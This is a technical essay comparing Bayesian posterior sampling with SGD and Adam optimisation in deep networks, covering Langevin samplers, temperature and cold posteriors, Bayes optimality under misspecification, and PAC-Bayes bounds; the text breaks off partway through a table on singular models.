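# Whether Bayesian posterior sampling generalises better than optimisation in deep networks, and how to compare them fairly

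## How optimisers and posterior samplers train a network, and what is being compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs or film reviews that their writers marked as favourable or unfavourable. Almost everyone trains networks by optimisation, in which an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights step by step to lower the error on the examples, then returns one set of weights. Bayesian posterior sampling instead gives every possible set of weights a probability given the examples, draws many sets at random according to those probabilities, and averages the predictions of the resulting networks.

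The question is whether the Bayesian procedure predicts better on examples that were not used in training. This matters in practice because storing and running many networks takes more memory and compute than storing and running one. The question is hard to answer because the two procedures share most of their components, and the result of a comparison can depend on a setting that has little to do with Bayesian inference.

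### Loss, likelihood, prior and posterior

A classifier is a network that assigns an input $x$ to one of a fixed list of labels. With weights $\theta$, it outputs a probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for each label $y$. The likelihood of $\theta$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels of all $n$ training examples. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners use the training loss (the cross-entropy), which is minus the average logarithm of those probabilities. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum being averaged if its correct label gets probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if that label gets 0.01. Practitioners use a separate test set, from the same source but kept out of training, to measure how well the network generalises.

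A network with enough weights can drive the training loss close to zero by memorising. The usual guard against this is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Bayesians reach the same penalty by another road. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. Bayes' rule then makes the posterior, the distribution after the data arrive, proportional to likelihood times prior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, write the posterior as $\exp(-U(\theta))$ up to a constant, where

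$$U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\;-\;\log p(\theta)$$

is the posterior energy. Weights with low energy have high posterior density. Dividing by $n$ turns the sum into the training loss, and for the Gaussian prior $-\log p(\theta)$ equals $|\theta|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so that

$$\frac{U(\theta)}{n} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{|\theta|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\;+\;\text{constant}.$$

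Minimising $U/n$ is therefore ordinary training with weight decay. The minimum is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. A narrow prior means strong decay, but because the prior term is divided by $n$, a prior of fixed width has less influence as the training set grows.

The formula can be used to check quickly whether an optimiser and a sampler are working on the same problem. Wenzel and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20, a convolutional network of twenty layers, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Their prior had variance 1, which implies a penalty of $|\theta|^2/100{,}000$. Their SGD baseline followed a published recipe for the Keras software library, with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.002. If that coefficient multiplies $|\theta|^2$ directly, as is conventional in Keras, it corresponds to a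 prior variance of 0.005, two hundred times smaller than the sampler's. The optimised and sampled networks therefore had different energies. Wenzel and colleagues gave both methods the same $U$ in other runs, where they varied the size of the training set. In those runs, they write, "the difference is between integration and optimization".

### The optimisers

Computing the gradient of $U/n$ exactly takes a pass through the whole training set. Optimisers instead estimate it at each step from a minibatch, a random handful of examples. Call this estimate $g_t$. SGD with momentum keeps a running velocity $m_t$ and moves the weights by it:

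$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} - \ell\, g_t,\qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + m_t .$$

Here $\ell$ is the learning rate and $\beta$, often 0.9, is the fraction of the velocity kept from one step to the next. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's lecture slides, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, compare the weights to a ball on a surface. Momentum damps the ball's swings across a steep ravine and speeds it up along a gentle slope, to at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the speed of plain gradient descent.

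The same slides introduced RMSprop, which gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a moving average of the squared gradient and divides by the root of it:

$$v_t = 0.9\, v_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t^2,\qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \ell\, g_t/\sqrt{v_t}.$$

An older method, rprop, used only the sign of the gradient, and Hinton and colleagues give an example of why that fails on minibatches. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of +0.1 on nine minibatches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients cancel, so the weight should stay about where it is, but a rule that uses only signs moves it nine steps one way and one step back. If the gradients are instead divided by a slowly changing average, they still roughly cancel.

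Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the two ideas. Adam averages both the gradient and its square, corrects each average for having started at zero, and steps by the ratio:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t,\quad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2,\quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

Kingma and Ba recommend a step size $\alpha$ of 0.001 for Adam. At each step the average of the gradient keeps 90% of its old value ($\beta_1$) and the average of the squares keeps 99.9% ($\beta_2$). The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, only guards against division by zero. With these values the first step has size $\alpha$; without the correction it would be about three times as long. RMSprop has no such correction. According to Kingma and Ba, its absence matters most when $\beta_2$ is close to 1, and can then make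 training diverge. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most commonly used adaptive optimisers in deep learning.

Multiplying the whole objective by a constant hardly matters for these optimisers, because the minimum stays in the same place. SGD takes the same path if the learning rate is divided by that constant. Adam's steps do not change, apart from the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The constant matters a great deal for a sampler, since doubling $U$ squares the posterior density and makes it more sharply peaked.

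### Langevin sampling

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned SGD into a sampler by adding Gaussian noise to each step. In the notation used here, their method, SGLD, has the update

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\, n g_t + \eta_t,\qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\varepsilon_t I),$$

where $n g_t$ estimates the gradient of $U$. The noise has variance equal to the step size $\varepsilon_t$, and a case with one weight shows why. Let the posterior be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, so that $U = \theta^2/(2s^2)$, and let the gradients be exact. Each step then multiplies the weight by $1-\varepsilon/(2s^2)$ and adds noise of variance $\varepsilon$. The shrinking and the noise balance when the weight's variance is

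$$\frac{s^2}{1-\varepsilon/(4s^2)},$$

which approaches the correct $s^2$ as the step size goes to zero. Take the noise away and the weight slides to zero, the MAP estimate. Leave the step size at $0.4\,s^2$ and the variance comes out 11% too large.

For posteriors of other shapes, *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives a short version of the argument in continuous time. Let $f$ be the target density, and let a point drift at rate $\tfrac12\nabla\log f$ while random noise of unit strength also moves it. If the point already has density $f$, then in one dimension the expected value of a smooth test function $h$ changes at the rate $\tfrac12\int (f h')'\,dx$. This is the integral of a derivative, so it is zero when $h$ is zero outside some bounded region. Because the expected value of every such $h$ stays constant, the density stays at $f$. The drift depends only on the gradient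 of $\log f$, in which the normalising constant drops out. This makes the method usable for a network, where computing the constant would mean integrating over all possible weights.

SGLD departs from this ideal by taking finite steps and using minibatch gradients. Welling and Teh argue that both errors fade as the steps shrink. If the gradient estimate has variance $V$, it adds variance $(\varepsilon/2)^2V$ to each step, while the injected noise adds $\varepsilon$, so the injected noise dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small. The algorithm therefore behaves like SGD early in a run, when the steps are large, and like a sampler later. An exact method would accept or reject each step using a test that needs the full training set. Welling and Teh drop this test because the probability of rejection approaches zero as the steps shrink.

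Small steps slow mixing, so the chain takes a long time to travel through the regions that hold the posterior's probability. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing the posterior once takes roughly a full pass through the data. Their convergence argument also requires the step sizes to shrink towards zero, which slows mixing further. They suggest holding the step size constant once it is small enough, which introduces a small bias. Preconditioned SGLD, a later variant, applies RMSprop-style scaling to the gradient and noise for each weight.

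### SGD with noise

SGLD belongs to a family that goes by the name SG-MCMC, for stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo. Many of its members carry momentum. Wenzel and colleagues use the update

$$m_t = (1-h\gamma)\,m_{t-1} - h n g_t + \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\,R_t,\qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + h\, m_t,$$

in which $h$ is a step of simulated time, $\gamma$ is a friction, $R_t$ is standard Gaussian noise and $T$ is the temperature, equal to 1 for the Bayesian posterior. The parameters look foreign to anyone who trains networks with SGD, but Wenzel and colleagues show that they translate exactly:

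$$h = \sqrt{\ell/n},\qquad \gamma = (1-\beta)\sqrt{n/\ell}.$$

With these values $h\gamma = 1-\beta$ and $h^2 n = \ell$. Writing $u_t$ for $h\,m_t$, the distance that the weights move in one step, gives

$$u_t = \beta\, u_{t-1} - \ell\, g_t + \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\beta)\,\ell\, T}{n}}\;R_t,\qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + u_t .$$

At $T=0$ the last term, which adds noise, disappears, and each update is the same as in SGD with momentum. The noise term is therefore the only difference between sampling and optimising here.

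The noise added at each step is small. Wenzel and colleagues ran their ResNet-20 sampler with an initial learning rate of 0.1, $\beta = 0.98$ and $n = 50{,}000$. At $T=1$ the formula gives each weight a random kick with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 per step. Because of momentum, a single kick would eventually move the weight by about 0.014 if no gradient opposed it.

The equivalence holds for a sampler with a constant step size and no preconditioning (rescaling the steps for different groups of weights). The sampler in the main experiments used preconditioning, re-estimating a scale for each layer once per pass through the data. It also lowered the step size along a cosine curve in repeated cycles, saving one network at the end of each cycle, where the simulation is most accurate. These changes bring the samples closer to the posterior, but they also mean that the methods in a published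 comparison of "SG-MCMC" and "SGD" seldom differ only in the noise term.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) keeps the accept-or-reject test and uses gradients from the full training set. In the version described in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2012), each iteration starts by drawing a new random momentum for the weights from a Gaussian distribution. The weights then move like a frictionless particle on a landscape whose height is $U$. This motion is simulated in $L$ "leapfrog" steps, each of which updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step. Perfect simulation would conserve the total energy $H$, which is $U$ plus the kinetic energy. Finite steps let $H$ drift a little, so the algorithm corrects for this by accepting the end point with probability $\min(1, \exp(H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}))$.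 If it rejects the end point, it counts the old weights again. Without a new momentum at each iteration, $U$ could never rise above the initial value of $H$, and part of the posterior would be unreachable. The proposal is exactly a full-data Langevin step when $L=1$, and taking many leapfrog steps lets the weights travel a long way in a consistent direction before the test. In the limit of long runs, HMC samples the posterior exactly, provided that it does not get trapped in one region. Every leapfrog step requires a pass through all the training data, so researchers use HMC on deep networks mostly as a reference for checking methods that need less computation.

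### Temperature

The temperature $T$ changes the target from $\exp(-U)$ to $\exp(-U/T)$. Lowering $T$ below 1 concentrates the distribution on the weights with the lowest $U$, and at $T=0$ only the MAP estimate remains. Wenzel and colleagues describe a temperature below 1 as overcounting the data by a factor of $1/T$, so at $T = 0.1$ the sampler treats every training example as if it had appeared ten times. Their finding that predictions improve at such temperatures is called the cold posterior effect. In the update rule above, $T$ appears only in the noise, whose standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. At $T = 10^{-4}$, the noise has a hundredth of the standard deviation needed to sample the Bayesian posterior, so any advantage at that temperature comes from a procedure much closer to SGD than to Bayesian sampling.

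Authors use the word "tempering" for two different operations. Wenzel and colleagues temper the whole posterior, prior included, with the energy

$$\frac{U(\theta)}{T} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta) - \frac{1}{T}\log p(\theta).$$

Others temper only the likelihood, so the term $-\log p(\theta)$ is not divided by the temperature. Variational methods, which use optimisation to fit a simple distribution to the posterior, do this whenever they reduce the weight on the term that pulls the fit towards the prior.

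Under full tempering, the MAP estimate is the same at every temperature because dividing $U$ by a constant does not move its minimum. When only the likelihood is tempered, the prior loses influence as $T$ falls, and the minimum moves towards the weights that best fit the training data without weight decay. For Gaussian priors, tempering the whole posterior with prior variance $\sigma^2$ gives the same distribution as tempering only the likelihood with prior variance $T\sigma^2$. Two papers that both report "$T = 0.1$" with a unit-variance prior may therefore be using priors whose variances effectively differ by a factor of ten. Tuning the temperature in one scheme is equivalent to tuning both the temperature and the prior variance in the other.

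### What counts as a better prediction

A posterior average predicts by averaging the probabilities from $S$ posterior draws,

$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,\theta^{(s)}),$$

and a deep ensemble, a group of networks that an optimiser has trained from different random starts, does the same with its members. Most studies then judge the probabilities by three measures.

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the most probable label is correct, regardless of how confident the network was. The test log-likelihood is the average of $\log \bar p$ for the correct labels, and its negative is the test cross-entropy, or NLL. The NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong answer that gives the true label a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.9, while one that gives it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, although both count the same for accuracy.

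The expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether confidence matches the rate of success. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by the probability of the top label, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights in proportion to the number of examples:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr| .$$

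If a network is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 80% of them, that group contributes a gap of 0.1. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and a classifier with a low ECE can still be inaccurate. For example, on a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero but is right one time in ten.

### Three comparisons under one phrase

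"Sampling generalises better than optimisation" can mean that one posterior draw outperforms one optimised network. This comparison comes nearest to isolating the effect of the noise term, since both networks have the same number of weights and take the same compute to run. It also puts the sampler at a disadvantage, because a draw is almost bound to fit the training data worse than the MAP estimate. For a Gaussian posterior over $d$ weights, the energy of a draw is on average $dT/2$ above the minimum. Bayesian theory justifies predicting with the average over draws, not with a single draw, so a poor single draw is weak evidence against the posterior.

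More often the claim is that a posterior average beats one optimised network. In the ResNet-20 experiment of Wenzel and colleagues, the average combined 27 networks from a run of 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data), while the SGD baseline was a single network trained for 200. If the sampler wins such a comparison, the cause could be the posterior, averaging in itself, or the longer run. A loss is stronger evidence, because the sampler had the advantages of averaging and a longer run. Other choices can favour the optimiser. For their second model, a classifier of film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues reported the best test result that SGD reached at the end of any epoch, because the network overfitted badly after the first ten. Using the test set to choose the baseline's stopping point biases the result in SGD's favour.

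The remaining comparison sets a posterior average against an equally large deep ensemble. Both methods average over networks, so any difference has to come from whether those networks are draws from the posterior or the end points of separate training runs. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for sampling, call deep ensembles a strong baseline and add that they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. If so, the comparison is between two different kinds of average, though "equally large" still needs a definition. Sommer and Rügamer compare methods by running time on a small regression task, where one sampling chain of 1,000 draws did about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks that took longer to train. However, the chain requires running almost thirty times as many networks for each prediction.

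## What theory says about averaging over the posterior

Suppose that the true weights $\theta^*$ are drawn from the prior, and that the training and test labels are drawn from the model $p(y\mid x,\theta^*)$. Then no predictor that uses only the training data $D$ and a test input $x$ has a lower expected log loss than the exact posterior average. Fushiki (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models*, credits this result to a 1975 paper by John Aitchison. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), which concerns networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction, proves that the best predictor is also unique, apart from cases of probability zero.

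Given $D$, the posterior is by definition the distribution of $\theta^*$. The test label therefore has probability

$$\bar p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Let some other predictor give the labels probabilities $q(y)$. Its expected log loss is

$$-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)\;+\;\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\bar p$ and $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q=\bar p$. This holds for every $D$ and $x$, so it also holds on average over them. The proof does not depend on how $q$ is obtained, so it covers SGD, Adam and deep ensembles.

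Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the first toss lands heads. The MAP estimate is then a coin that always lands heads, which has infinite loss if the next toss is tails. The posterior average gives heads a probability of 2/3. Its expected loss on the next toss, over coins drawn from this prior, is 0.637, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 1/2. If the coin is fair, however, the posterior average has an expected loss of 0.752, while always predicting 1/2 still has 0.693. As *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors* (2024) explains, the best prediction depends on the true parameters, and the posterior average is optimal only in expectation over the prior.

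### Which conditions a deep network meets

The theorem assumes the right prior, the right likelihood, exact inference and an average over many problems. In practice, deep learning departs from all four assumptions.

The theorem requires a correct prior, but researchers usually choose a Gaussian because it is convenient. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for their ResNet-20 from a Gaussian with unit variance and ran the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical network gave most of its probability to the same few classes whatever the image showed, so a dataset labelled by such networks would look nothing like CIFAR-10. The architecture may still favour simple functions, since far more weight settings may implement them than complicated ones. This could make the Gaussian prior tolerable, but it doesn't show that the prior is correct.

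The likelihood is also doubtful. It treats the labels as independent draws given the weights, but common practices such as training on altered copies of each image break this assumption. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) note that larger models trained on more data steadily improve, and infer that the processes generating the data are more complex than the models people fit. Inference is inexact too, because a sampler replaces the integral over the posterior with a finite number of approximate draws.

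The posterior average is optimal on average over problems, but a benchmark is a single problem, with one $\theta^*$ if it has any. Adding test images does not change that, because they all share the same $\theta^*$. Even with a perfect prior, an optimiser could therefore beat the posterior average on CIFAR-10, just as always predicting a probability of 1/2 beats it on a coin that happens to be fair.

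The choice of log loss matters less. When the conditions hold, $\bar p$ is the true probability of each label given all the information available to the predictor, so picking the label with the highest $\bar p$ also maximises expected accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues tested a case where the conditions hold. They drew the weights of small networks from the prior, used those networks to generate labels, and sampled the posterior with both HMC and SG-MCMC. The networks had one to three layers with ten hidden units per layer. Predictions from both samplers were best at $T=1$, as the theorem requires. This result is a good check on the samplers, but it gives no reason to expect the same on photographs.

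### The gain from averaging itself

For any set of networks and any test example, the log loss of the averaged probability is at most the average of the networks' separate log losses. This follows from Jensen's inequality because $-\log p$ is convex, and it does not depend on Bayes' rule.

If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average about 0.655. Averaging their predictions gives a probability of 0.6, which has a lower loss of about 0.511. If both networks had assigned 0.6, averaging would not have reduced the loss, so the gain depends on the networks disagreeing.

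In this example the better network alone, with a loss of 0.105, beats the average. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the average does no worse than the networks' mean loss, not that it matches the best network. The average can beat every network when they fail on different examples. Suppose the two networks swap places on a second image. Each then has a mean loss of 0.655 over the two images, while the average has a loss of 0.511 on both.

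This guarantee does not extend to accuracy. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) recall in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that in two-class problems a majority vote can have up to twice the average error of its voters. If 51% of the networks are wrong on each image, the average error is 51% and the vote is wrong on every image.

Averaging any collection of networks that disagree, including a deep ensemble, produces the Jensen gain, so the gain is not evidence for the posterior in particular. The optimality theorem further shows that the posterior gives the best weights for the average.

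### Posterior averages and point estimates when the model is wrong

To explain why Bayes might win, Wenzel and colleagues cite theoretical work by Komaki (1996) and Fushiki in which posterior prediction can beat point estimates. In Fushiki's work, this can happen even when the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its parameter settings gives the true distribution. According to Fushiki, Komaki proved that the posterior average has a useful component outside the model. For example, a mixture of Gaussians is usually not a Gaussian, so averaging can produce predictions that no single parameter setting can.

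How much this helps depends on how the model is wrong. For a model with $m$ parameters and a large number $N$ of observations, Fushiki gives the advantage of the posterior average over the maximum-likelihood fit as approximately

$$\frac{1}{2N}\Bigl(\operatorname{tr}[GH^{-1}]-m\Bigr).$$

Here $H$ is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, and $G$ is the average outer product of its gradient with itself. If the model is correct, $G=H$, the trace equals $m$, and the two methods generalise equally well at this order. If the model is wrong, either can generalise better.

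Averaging over the posterior widens the prediction, which helps a model that assumes too little noise and hurts one that assumes too much. Suppose a model assumes Gaussian observations with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, with a flat prior and $N=100$. The fitted model predicts the next observation with a variance of 1, while the posterior average has a variance of 1.01 because it includes uncertainty about the mean. Compared with the fitted model, the posterior average has an expected loss that is 0.015 lower if the true variance is 4, and about 0.004 higher if the true variance is 0.25.

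Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, expect the favourable case to be the common one, because standard errors that allow for misspecification are usually larger than those that do not. They also find a clear advantage for the posterior average when the model is correct, where Fushiki finds a tie. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues score a joint prediction of a whole new dataset, in which the early observations help to predict the later ones. Researchers score test images one at a time, so Fushiki's tie is more relevant here.

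Fushiki's main result is also less friendly to Bayes than the citation suggests. It concerns bagging, in which one resamples the training data with replacement, fits the model to each resample by maximum likelihood, and averages the predictions. Whenever $G\neq H$, bagging beats the posterior average for large $N$, by

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\lambda_i-1)^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H^{-1/2}GH^{-1/2}$. In the example with true variance 4 this comes to 0.045, three times what the posterior average gained over the single fit. The refitted means vary by as much as the real noise makes them vary, whereas the width of the posterior depends on the noise that the model assumes. Li and colleagues correct the width directly, replacing the posterior with a Gaussian of covariance $H^{-1}GH^{-1}/N$, and prove that for large samples the result never predicts worse than the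 ordinary posterior average.

So an average of optimised fits can beat the posterior average, at least in simple models. Deep ensembles resemble bagging, but the theorem does not apply to them directly because their members usually train on the same data and differ only in their random starts. More fundamentally, these formulas assume a unique best parameter setting, an invertible $H$ and many observations per parameter. A neural network has no unique best setting, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A ResNet-20 also has several times more weights than CIFAR-10 has training images.

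### The PAC-Bayes argument

PAC-Bayes theory approaches the question without assuming that the model is right. It bounds the test loss of networks drawn from a distribution $\rho$ over weights, using their training loss and the distance of $\rho$ from the prior $\pi$. ("PAC" stands for probably approximately correct.) Write $\hat L(\theta)$ for the training loss and $L(\theta)$ for the expected test loss, and let the loss lie between $a$ and $b$. In one version given by Germain and colleagues, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets, every $\rho$ satisfies

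$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{(b-a)^2}{2}.$$

To find the $\rho$ with the lowest bound, multiply the terms that depend on $\rho$ by $n$ and rearrange:

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\rho\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\bigr)-\ln Z,\qquad Z=\int \pi(\theta)\,e^{-n\hat L(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

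Only the divergence from the posterior depends on $\rho$, and it is zero when $\rho$ is the posterior. The Bayes posterior therefore minimises the bound.

Masegosa (2019) turns this into a criticism in *Learning under Model Misspecification*. The left-hand side of the bound is the average loss of single draws, but the goal is to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction. By Jensen's inequality the second loss is no larger than the first, and the distribution that minimises one may not minimise the other. With enough data the posterior concentrates on the best single model, which is the right outcome only if no mixture of models predicts better, as when the model class contains the true distribution.

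In the one-parameter example with a true variance of 4, the best single model has an expected loss of 2.92, and the posterior average approaches that loss as data accumulate. Spreading the mean over a Gaussian of variance 3 would make the averaged prediction match the true distribution exactly, with a loss of 2.11, but the posterior does not converge to that Gaussian. With a true variance of 0.25, no mixture improves on the best single model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that in linear regression the posterior can fail to converge even to the best single model.

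Masegosa tightens the bound by subtracting a term for disagreement between draws. This term is the variance across draws of the probability given to the observed outcome, divided by twice the square of that probability's maximum. For the two networks that give the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the variance is 0.09. Taking the maximum as 1, the term is 0.045, about a third of the true Jensen gain of 0.144. Minimising the new bound favours distributions whose members disagree. *PAC$^m$-Bayes* (2020) achieves a similar effect by training on the logarithm of the average likelihood of several draws, rather than the usual average of their log-likelihoods.

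Masegosa tested networks with 20 hidden units on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The networks either classified an image or predicted its lower half from its upper half. Methods with the disagreement term generally had a lower test NLL than the same methods without it, except on CIFAR-10 classification, where none of the variational methods beat the MAP estimate. All members of an ensemble started from the same weights and were trained on the same minibatches, so only the disagreement term could make them differ. These experiments support rewarding disagreement, but they provide little evidence about the exact posterior, since the Bayesian baseline was a Gaussian approximation that treats every weight as independent.

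A bound's minimiser is also weak evidence for which distribution to use, because it depends on the choice of bound. The version above never falls below $(b-a)^2/2$, however much data there is. Germain and colleagues give another that does converge, in which the KL term is divided by $\sqrt n$. Its minimiser is proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\sqrt n\,\hat L(\theta)}$, which is a posterior with the likelihood tempered at $T=\sqrt n$, or about 224 for CIFAR-10. This doesn't justify using that temperature. Masegosa's point still holds because it rests on the gap between two losses, which exists whichever bound is used.

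### Whether one can do better than Bayes

With unlimited compute, you cannot do better than Bayesian updating if the conditions of the theorem hold. Defenders of Bayesian methods sometimes leave out those conditions, but the claim is not true in general without them. For example, bagging beats the posterior average even in a model as simple as a Gaussian with the wrong variance.

A weaker claim survives without any assumption that the model is right. The quantity $-\ln Z$ is the total log loss from predicting the training labels one at a time, each with the posterior average based on the labels before it. If the prior gives probability $w$ to weights with a training loss of at most $\ell$, then $Z\ge w\,e^{-n\ell}$, and the average loss of those predictions is at most

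$$\ell+\frac{\ln(1/w)}{n}.$$

Bayesian prediction thus cannot fall far behind good single networks, provided that the prior gives them enough probability. With $n=50{,}000$ and $w=10^{-1000}$, the penalty is 0.046. With $w=10^{-50{,}000}$, it is 2.3, which equals the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes and makes the guarantee useless. Which value is more realistic for a real network depends on the prior. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole sequence, including the early predictions, so it does not establish whether the final posterior average predicts better than a network trained on all the data.

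Bayesian predictions depend on the prior. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) recounts Aitchison's proof that, for a Gaussian with unknown mean, the posterior average under a flat prior beats the maximum-likelihood prediction whatever the true mean is. In three or more dimensions, a different prior beats the flat one, whatever the true mean is.

Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a related fault in the priors used for networks. They used the output of a ReLU network with Gaussian weights of fixed variance as the prior for an unknown mean vector. This prior gives too little probability to large values, so the posterior mean shrinks large signals too much, and for some true means it does worse than reporting the observation itself. Putting a suitable prior on the output variance corrects this in five or more dimensions,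 and the correction also works for predictive distributions. The result is narrow, since it covers one fixed input and uses a worst-case standard, but it shows that changing the prior can fix a Bayesian predictor without giving up Bayes' rule.

Misspecification alone also doesn't explain why networks should prefer low temperatures. In the one-parameter example at temperature $T$, the averaged prediction has variance $1+T/100$. The best temperature is about 304 if the true variance is 4, and zero if it is 0.25. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians who temper posteriors to protect against a wrong model have mostly studied $T>1$. Masegosa's alternative posteriors are also more spread out than the Bayesian one. A cold posterior effect needs the opposite kind of error, as in the case where the true variance is 0.25. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024)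 proves more generally that misspecification produces the effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits.

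## Why training loss does not settle test accuracy

A Langevin sampler at $T=1$ should finish training with a higher loss than Adam even when both work correctly. Adam moves the weights towards a minimum, while the sampler's noise keeps pushing them away from it. Theory predicts roughly how large the difference in loss should be, and explains why that difference is a poor guide to which network predicts better.

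### How far a draw sits above the minimum

Suppose that the training loss is quadratic near its minimum $\hat\theta$, with curvature $h_i$ along each of $k$ directions:

$$\hat L(\theta)=\hat L(\hat\theta)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_i(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2 .$$

If the prior is weak, the posterior density is proportional to $\exp(-n\hat L/T)$, so coordinate $i$ of a draw has variance $T/(nh_i)$. This variation adds $\tfrac12h_i\times T/(nh_i)=T/(2n)$ to the loss on average. The curvature $h_i$ cancels because draws vary less along steeper directions. All $k$ directions together add $kT/(2n)$, which is 0.1 for $k=10{,}000$, $n=50{,}000$ and $T=1$.

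Here $k$ can be much smaller than the number of weights $d$. The earlier figure of $dT/2$ for the energy $U$ covers all $d$ weights because $U$ includes the prior term, but the training loss rises only along directions that the data constrain. With prior variance $\sigma^2$, a direction with curvature $h_i$ adds $nh_i\sigma^2/(1+nh_i\sigma^2)$ to $k$. For $\sigma^2=1$ and $n=50{,}000$, a direction with curvature 1/50,000 adds one half.

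Zhang proves a related result without assuming a quadratic loss. When one tempers only the likelihood, the derivative of the draws' expected total training loss with respect to $1/T$ is minus the variance of the total log-likelihood. The derivative is never positive, so cooling the posterior never raises the expected training loss of its draws. Cooling can raise or lower the test loss, as Zhang shows with exact posteriors for linear regression.

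### The accounting for a regular model

A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data pin down the parameters, is positive definite. Suppose the model is also correct, with true parameters $\theta^*$, and let $L_0$ be the test loss at $\theta^*$, which is the lowest possible. For large $n$, $\hat\theta$ varies around $\theta^*$ from one dataset to another with variance $1/(nh_i)$ in direction $i$, which is also the variance of the posterior at $T=1$.

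The training loss at $\theta^*$ is therefore $k/(2n)$ above its minimum on average. Since the expected training loss at $\theta^*$ is $L_0$, the expected training loss at the optimum $\hat\theta$ is $L_0-k/(2n)$. On test data, $\theta^*$ has the minimum loss, and the loss at $\hat\theta$ is $k/(2n)$ higher on average. A posterior draw adds a second, independent displacement of the same size, which raises both training and test loss by another $k/(2n)$. Averaging the predictions of many draws removes this increase.

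*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) derives these values as a special case of relations that also cover neural networks. The table gives the special case and the general relations at $T=1$, with losses taken relative to $L_0$ and multiplied by $n$. The symbols in the last two columns are explained below.

| Predictor | Regular: training | Regular: test | Singular: training | Singular: test |
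|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum (maximum likelihood) | $-k/2$ | $+k/2$ | $-C$ | $+C$ |
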